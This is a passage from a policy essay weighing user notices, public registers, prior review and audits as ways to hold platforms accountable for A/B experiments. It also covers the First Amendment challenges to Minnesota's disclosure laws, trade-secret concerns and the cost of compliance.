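| Notice to users | Users, for their own tests | Users, if the notice explains it | Users, if the company also writes afterwards | Nobody asked for consent |
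| Public register | Nobody, unless users can look up their own tests | Everyone | Everyone, perhaps after a delay | The company secretly learns how to manipulate people |
| Independent review beforehand | Nobody | The reviewers | Nobody, since the test hasn't happened | The company exposes people to needless risk |
| Confidential audit | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor | Nobody can check the company's conduct |

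A notice comes closest to treating users as people whose agreement matters, but it satisfies the demand for consent only if they can refuse the test and keep using the service. It is also the design most likely to distort results, though platforms could reduce the distortion by asking permission once in advance and giving the details afterwards.

A register is more useful against manipulation because it can reach people who were never in the test. For example, a public entry on StubHub's test of showing fees late in checkout could have warned later buyers, or at least journalists and regulators, that the design raised spending. A register would have to include the metric and the effect on revenue, which Minnesota's rules leave out. It should also record what the company did next, because a harmful version does much more harm if the company releases it to everyone.

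A register or a notice does little to protect someone in a control group who needs a safeguard now. The register may reveal the problem a year too late, and the notice may leave her to work out how serious the risk is. Reviewers whose decisions bind the company can reduce the size of the control group, exclude teenagers or require a rule for stopping early. Before TikTok withheld the safeguard from 15 million people, such reviewers could have asked why it needed so many.

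An auditor can check what a company says about its tests against its records, which may include tests it never disclosed. But if the auditor reports only to the company and a regulator, users don't learn about the tests and so can't leave, complain or protect themselves. A confidential audit therefore only partly answers critics who object to unaccountable power. It answers them better if the regulator can punish the company and the auditor hears complaints from users.

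The designs work better together. Reviewers and auditors could check a register for missing or misleading entries, and users could look up their own finished tests in it. Someone who thinks ordinary testing needs no special permission could accept a register, because registering a test doesn't imply that it is suspect and makes public what the company learned. A test of a button colour would need only a register entry, while a test that withholds a safeguard or tries to change people's moods would also need review beforehand and, where possible, consent.

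### Can a government make companies publish their tests?

The US constitution limits laws that force people or companies to speak. NetChoice argues that ranking content by algorithm involves editorial decisions. According to MediaPost's *Minnesota Transparency Law Violates First Amendment, NetChoice Argues*, the group says that Minnesota cannot demand disclosure of these algorithms, just as it could not make a newspaper reveal how it chooses its stories. The group also argues that the law is too vague, because platforms must explain how they assess "the quality of content" and nobody can be sure what that requires.

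The comparison with newspapers has some support, because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated the way platforms choose and arrange posts as expression. But requiring a platform to publish a test's result doesn't force it to change its feed, and courts are more willing to allow laws that make businesses state facts about what they sell.

Minnesota relies on this in a separate lawsuit over a 2025 law that makes platforms show a mental health warning whenever someone signs in. In the *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), the state's lawyers argue that the warning is commercial speech, like a calorie count on a menu. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Zauderer* (1985), a government can require such a statement if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a public interest, and not unduly burdensome. The brief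 cites a 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court in New York treated a neutral duty to disclose moderation policies as a regulation of commercial speech, and a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in California took the same view of a law requiring AI developers to summarise their training data.

In 2024, however, the federal appeals court for the western states found that a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made platforms report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The judges thought this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

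A duty to publish experiments seems easier to defend than either that law or the warning label. A company that reports "Half of these users saw the fee at checkout, and they spent 21% more" is stating a fact, using figures it already has. NetChoice has a better argument against the parts of Minnesota's act that make platforms explain how they judge quality, because that is closer to asking an editor for reasons. A court could strike down those parts and keep the clause on experiments. The clause would be more likely to survive if lawmakers defined an experiment clearly and asked for numbers rather than explanations.

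Settlements can avoid this problem because a company can agree to terms that a law couldn't impose on it. Calvert (2026) reports in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* the criticism that some of the changes Meta agreed to would be unconstitutional if a statute required them. Future settlements could require a register of tests in the same way. But settlements bind only the companies that sign them, and a company under pressure may accept terms that no legislature has debated.

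### Trade secrets and cost

NetChoice says the Minnesota act would force companies to give away "extremely valuable and confidential information". This is a reasonable worry about a test that has just ended, but delaying publication by a year would remove much of the information's value to rivals.

Delaying disclosure also makes it less useful to users, who could pay hidden fees for a year before learning what the company knew. A register could therefore have a short deadline for tests that affect prices, safety or children, and a longer one for everything else. If a result would help spammers or hackers, the company could give it only to a regulator and publish the reason for keeping it secret.

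The cost of a rule depends on whether companies must register their tests or have them reviewed. Suppose a company runs 20,000 tests a year. Registering them would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time jobs, if staff spent 15 minutes writing up each one. Reviewing them all would take 200,000 hours, or more than 100 full-time jobs, if five reviewers spent two hours each on every test. Reviewing only the riskiest 1% would take 2,000 hours, or a little over one job. These times are guesses, and redesigning software or checking results could cost a small company relatively more, but the largest platforms could clearly afford a register.

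If the company alone decides which tests belong in the riskiest 1%, it may label a test of teenagers' feeds as routine. A public register would help because outsiders could look for tests that should have been reviewed, and an auditor could check a random sample of the tests not sent to review.

### Notices that nobody reads

Users would probably ignore most notices about tests, just as they ignore terms of service. People have to acknowledge Minnesota's warning label at every sign-in, and they may well come to dismiss it without thinking.

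This objection is strong against rules that rely on users to protect themselves, but much weaker against a register. A register needs only a few careful readers, such as journalists, researchers, rival companies and lawyers. Few Instacart customers took part in the price comparison that helped end the company's tests, but all customers benefited. A register can also influence a company before anyone reads it, because staff who must publish a test's purpose and result may decide not to run one they would be ashamed of.

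Companies could respond by filling the register with thousands of trivial entries or by describing tests in language outsiders can't understand. A standard form would make this harder. It could require the dates, the number of people in each group, a screenshot or short description of each version, the metric, the result and the company's decision, all in a searchable format. An outsider could then find every test that withheld a safety feature from more than a million people without reading through the trivial entries.
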